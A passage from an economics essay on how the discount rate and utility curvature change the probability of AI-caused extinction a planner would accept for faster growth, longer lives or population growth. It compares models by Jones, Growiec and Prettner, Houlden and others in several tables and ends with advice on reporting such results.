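| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 267 years | 3,567 years |

Lowering ρ more than doubles the tolerable immediate risk at η = 1, as it does in the running model when rapid growth never ends. But at η = 1.5, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% cuts the tolerable risk by more than two-thirds.

Growiec and Prettner mention only the first pattern in their text. They write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because patience raises the value of the growth that follows if all goes well. In their table, that is true for η = 1 but false for η = 1.5, which they prefer, and for η = 2. Their explanation omits that patience also raises the value of what extinction would destroy.

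At η = 1.5, the direction of the change does not depend on their utility scale. With v held at 6, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% still reduces the tolerable risk from 16% to 4.3%.

### Extinction at a later date

Patience has a simpler effect when extinction is certain but delayed. The benefits come before the date and the losses after it, so a planner who gives more weight to later years wants a later date, whatever the value of η. Applying the same test to the running model, with 10% growth, gives these dates:

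| ρ | Earliest acceptable date, η = 1 | Earliest acceptable date, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 95 years | 210 years |
| 0.1% | 890 years | 5,200 years |

Stern's planner now requires 890 years of rapid growth before extinction and Nordhaus's only 210, so Stern's is the more cautious, as in climate policy. Stern's planner would accept a 75% chance of immediate extinction but refuse an AI that guaranteed eight centuries of rapid growth and then killed everyone. Both decisions follow from giving great weight to the distant future. The gamble offers a 25% chance of endless growth, while extinction at a fixed date rules out everything after that date.

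A chance of delayed extinction combines the two effects. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that seems safe at first but may cause extinction after 50 years. With η at 1 and growth of 30%, a planner with a ρ of 3% would accept this AI even if extinction were certain. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is 84% when ρ is 1%, and 89% when ρ is 0.2%. Reducing ρ makes the planner more cautious at first, because the loss in 50 years counts for more. At very low values of ρ the delay hardly matters, and the choice starts to resemble the immediate gamble.

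Another possibility is a yearly risk that lasts only while the AI is running, as in Jones's simpler model, where ρ has no effect. At a risk of 1% a year, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if η is 1, 4.5 years if it is 2 and 2.4 years if it is 3, with total risks of 33%, 4% and 2%. At a risk of 2% a year, the planner never turns it on at any of these values, because a year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start, which is more than the ratio of growth to risk, five.

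That model also assumes that growth stops when the AI stops running. Houlden's extension of Jones allows the economy to keep growing at 2% a year afterwards. With η at 1.01 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which reduces the total risk from 31% to 14%. Leaving out ordinary growth therefore greatly overstates how much risk is worth accepting for AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is that when the danger comes from existing technology, faster progress reduces the risk at any positive ρ. A modeller who reports only that "a lower discount rate makes society more cautious" omits the source of the danger, which determines whether the statement is true.

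### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. In his 2023 working paper, Jones supposed that it would cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, this raises the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 29% if η is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if η is 3.

Jones's explanation is that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds little once utility nears its upper bound, but extra years of life keep adding value, so a planner can weigh lives saved from disease directly against lives lost to AI.

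Less discounting then has opposite effects, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. These are his cutoffs for a singularity with η at 2:

| | ρ of 2% | ρ of 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves mortality unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI halves mortality | 30% | 91% |

(The values of ρ assume that births equal deaths before AI arrives.)

Most of the 91% comes from population growth. Jones assumes AI halves the death rate but doesn't change the birth rate, so the population grows by 0.5% a year forever, which lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. Welfare with AI is 7/0.0005 = 14,000, compared with 1,233 without it. Half of that 14,000 comes from people living more than 1,386 years from now, when the population would be about a thousand times today's.

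If births fell by the same amount as deaths, the effective rate would stay at 0.55% and the cutoff would return to 3.1%. People would live twice as long, but this would add no value in the model, which counts years of life regardless of whether one person or two live them. The same medical progress is enormously valuable in Bostrom's calculations for people alive today, because they do not count a new person as a replacement for one who dies.

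Jones anticipated the objection about population growth and answered it with a second example. In it, the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed span, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population once, after which it stays constant. Total welfare also doubles, so a planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. A large tolerance for risk therefore does not require endless population growth, though it still requires that births not fall.

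The published version of the paper takes a similar approach and gets a lower break-even risk. According to Houlden's summary of Jones, it uses one discount rate for a person's own later years and another for people born later. Someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying who discounts their own future at 1% counts a lifetime as 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years. Halving mortality raises that to 1/(0.005 + 0.01) = 67 years, so the break-even risk is 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

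Every generation gains in the same proportion, so the discount rate applied to later generations cancels out. In a 2025 presentation, Jones says that the willingness to take a risk of about 25% remains even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The 91% figure depends on an assumption he later replaced, and citations of it should include that caveat. In the revised version, the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over future generations barely matters to the mortality result, but a person's own impatience does affect it. The cutoff is 50%, as in the fixed-lifespan example, if people don't discount their own future, and only 8% if they discount it at 5%.

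Growiec and Prettner point out that births can offset individual deaths but not extinction, which is a reason to doubt that the units are really the same. A planner who counts only total years of life cannot account for that difference.

### Population growth as a benefit of AI

Jones's original model allows AI to affect deaths but not births. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, harsimony (2024) finds this odd, because an AI able to double lifespans could presumably affect birth rates too, and the population might grow much faster if it included digital minds. The post replaces births minus deaths with a single rate of population growth. If AI raises that rate from 1% to 2% a year, the tolerable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the original model.

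Patient societies then accept more risk even though each person's utility has a ceiling. Take the running model with η at 2, and suppose that AI also raises population growth from zero to 1% a year:

| ρ | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 69% |
| 1.1% | 91% |
| 1% or less | Anything short of certain extinction |

The number of people has no ceiling, so population growth has the same effect here as unlimited consumption growth when η is 1. If ρ is no higher than the rate of population growth, welfare with AI is infinite. A planner with Stern's ρ and an η of 2, who would refuse a 1% risk for faster growth alone, would now accept a 99% risk. This result depends on the population growing indefinitely, and on counting an additional happy person as a gain equal to the loss of an existing one. Many people who favour a ρ of zero would reject the second assumption.

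harsimony also thinks these answers too reckless, partly because humanity may face more than one such decision. A society that accepted a 52% risk five times would have less than a 3% chance of surviving. The post tries two ways of making additional people count for less as the population grows. One uses the logarithm of population and tolerates a 36% risk. The other applies to population the kind of curvature that η applies to consumption, and tolerates 8%.

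These corrections raise the problem of the utility scale again. The derivation of the logarithmic version sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the welfare of everyone now alive is given a value of zero. Measuring population in another unit would change the tolerable risk. A modeller who wants diminishing returns to population has to decide how bad it would be to lose the present population, just as Jones had to decide what a year of life is worth.

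### How to report the results

An economist publishing a tolerable risk could make its dependence on discounting visible in four steps.

1. Vary ρ and η together. Changing one at a time from a single starting point hides the reversal near η = 1. The grid should include pairs that fit the same market return, since those can also disagree by a factor of more than 100.
2. Hold v fixed while η changes, by resetting the constant in the utility function each time. Test other values of v separately.
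3. State the kind of risk and the kind of benefit. Readers need to know whether extinction is immediate, delayed or spread over many years, how long the fast growth lasts, and whether AI changes mortality or the size of the population.
4. Show where the recommendation changes. A tolerable risk of 4.3% or 0.54% makes no practical difference to someone who thinks the real risk is 10%, or one in a thousand.

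The next table shows the first two steps for the running model. Extinction is immediate, growth with AI stays at 10% forever, and neither mortality nor population changes.

| η | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 0.5% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62% | 42% | 29% |
| 1.1 | 16% | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.67% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

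For the fourth step, choose a probability of extinction and find the η at which the planner switches from adopting AI to refusing it.

| Real risk of extinction | Refuse if η is above, with Stern's ρ | Refuse if η is above, with Nordhaus's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.71 | 3.64 |
| 5% | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 1.21 |

If the real risk is 5%, both planners adopt AI when η is below 1.26 and both refuse it when η is above 1.90. Their disagreement about ρ changes the decision only when η is between those values, as Growiec and Prettner's preferred 1.5 is. At a risk of 20%, the range is so narrow that almost any dispute over the decision must be about η, v or what AI offers besides growth. At 1%, the range is 1.71 to 3.64, so the choice between Stern's ρ and Nordhaus's matters most to people who think the danger is small.
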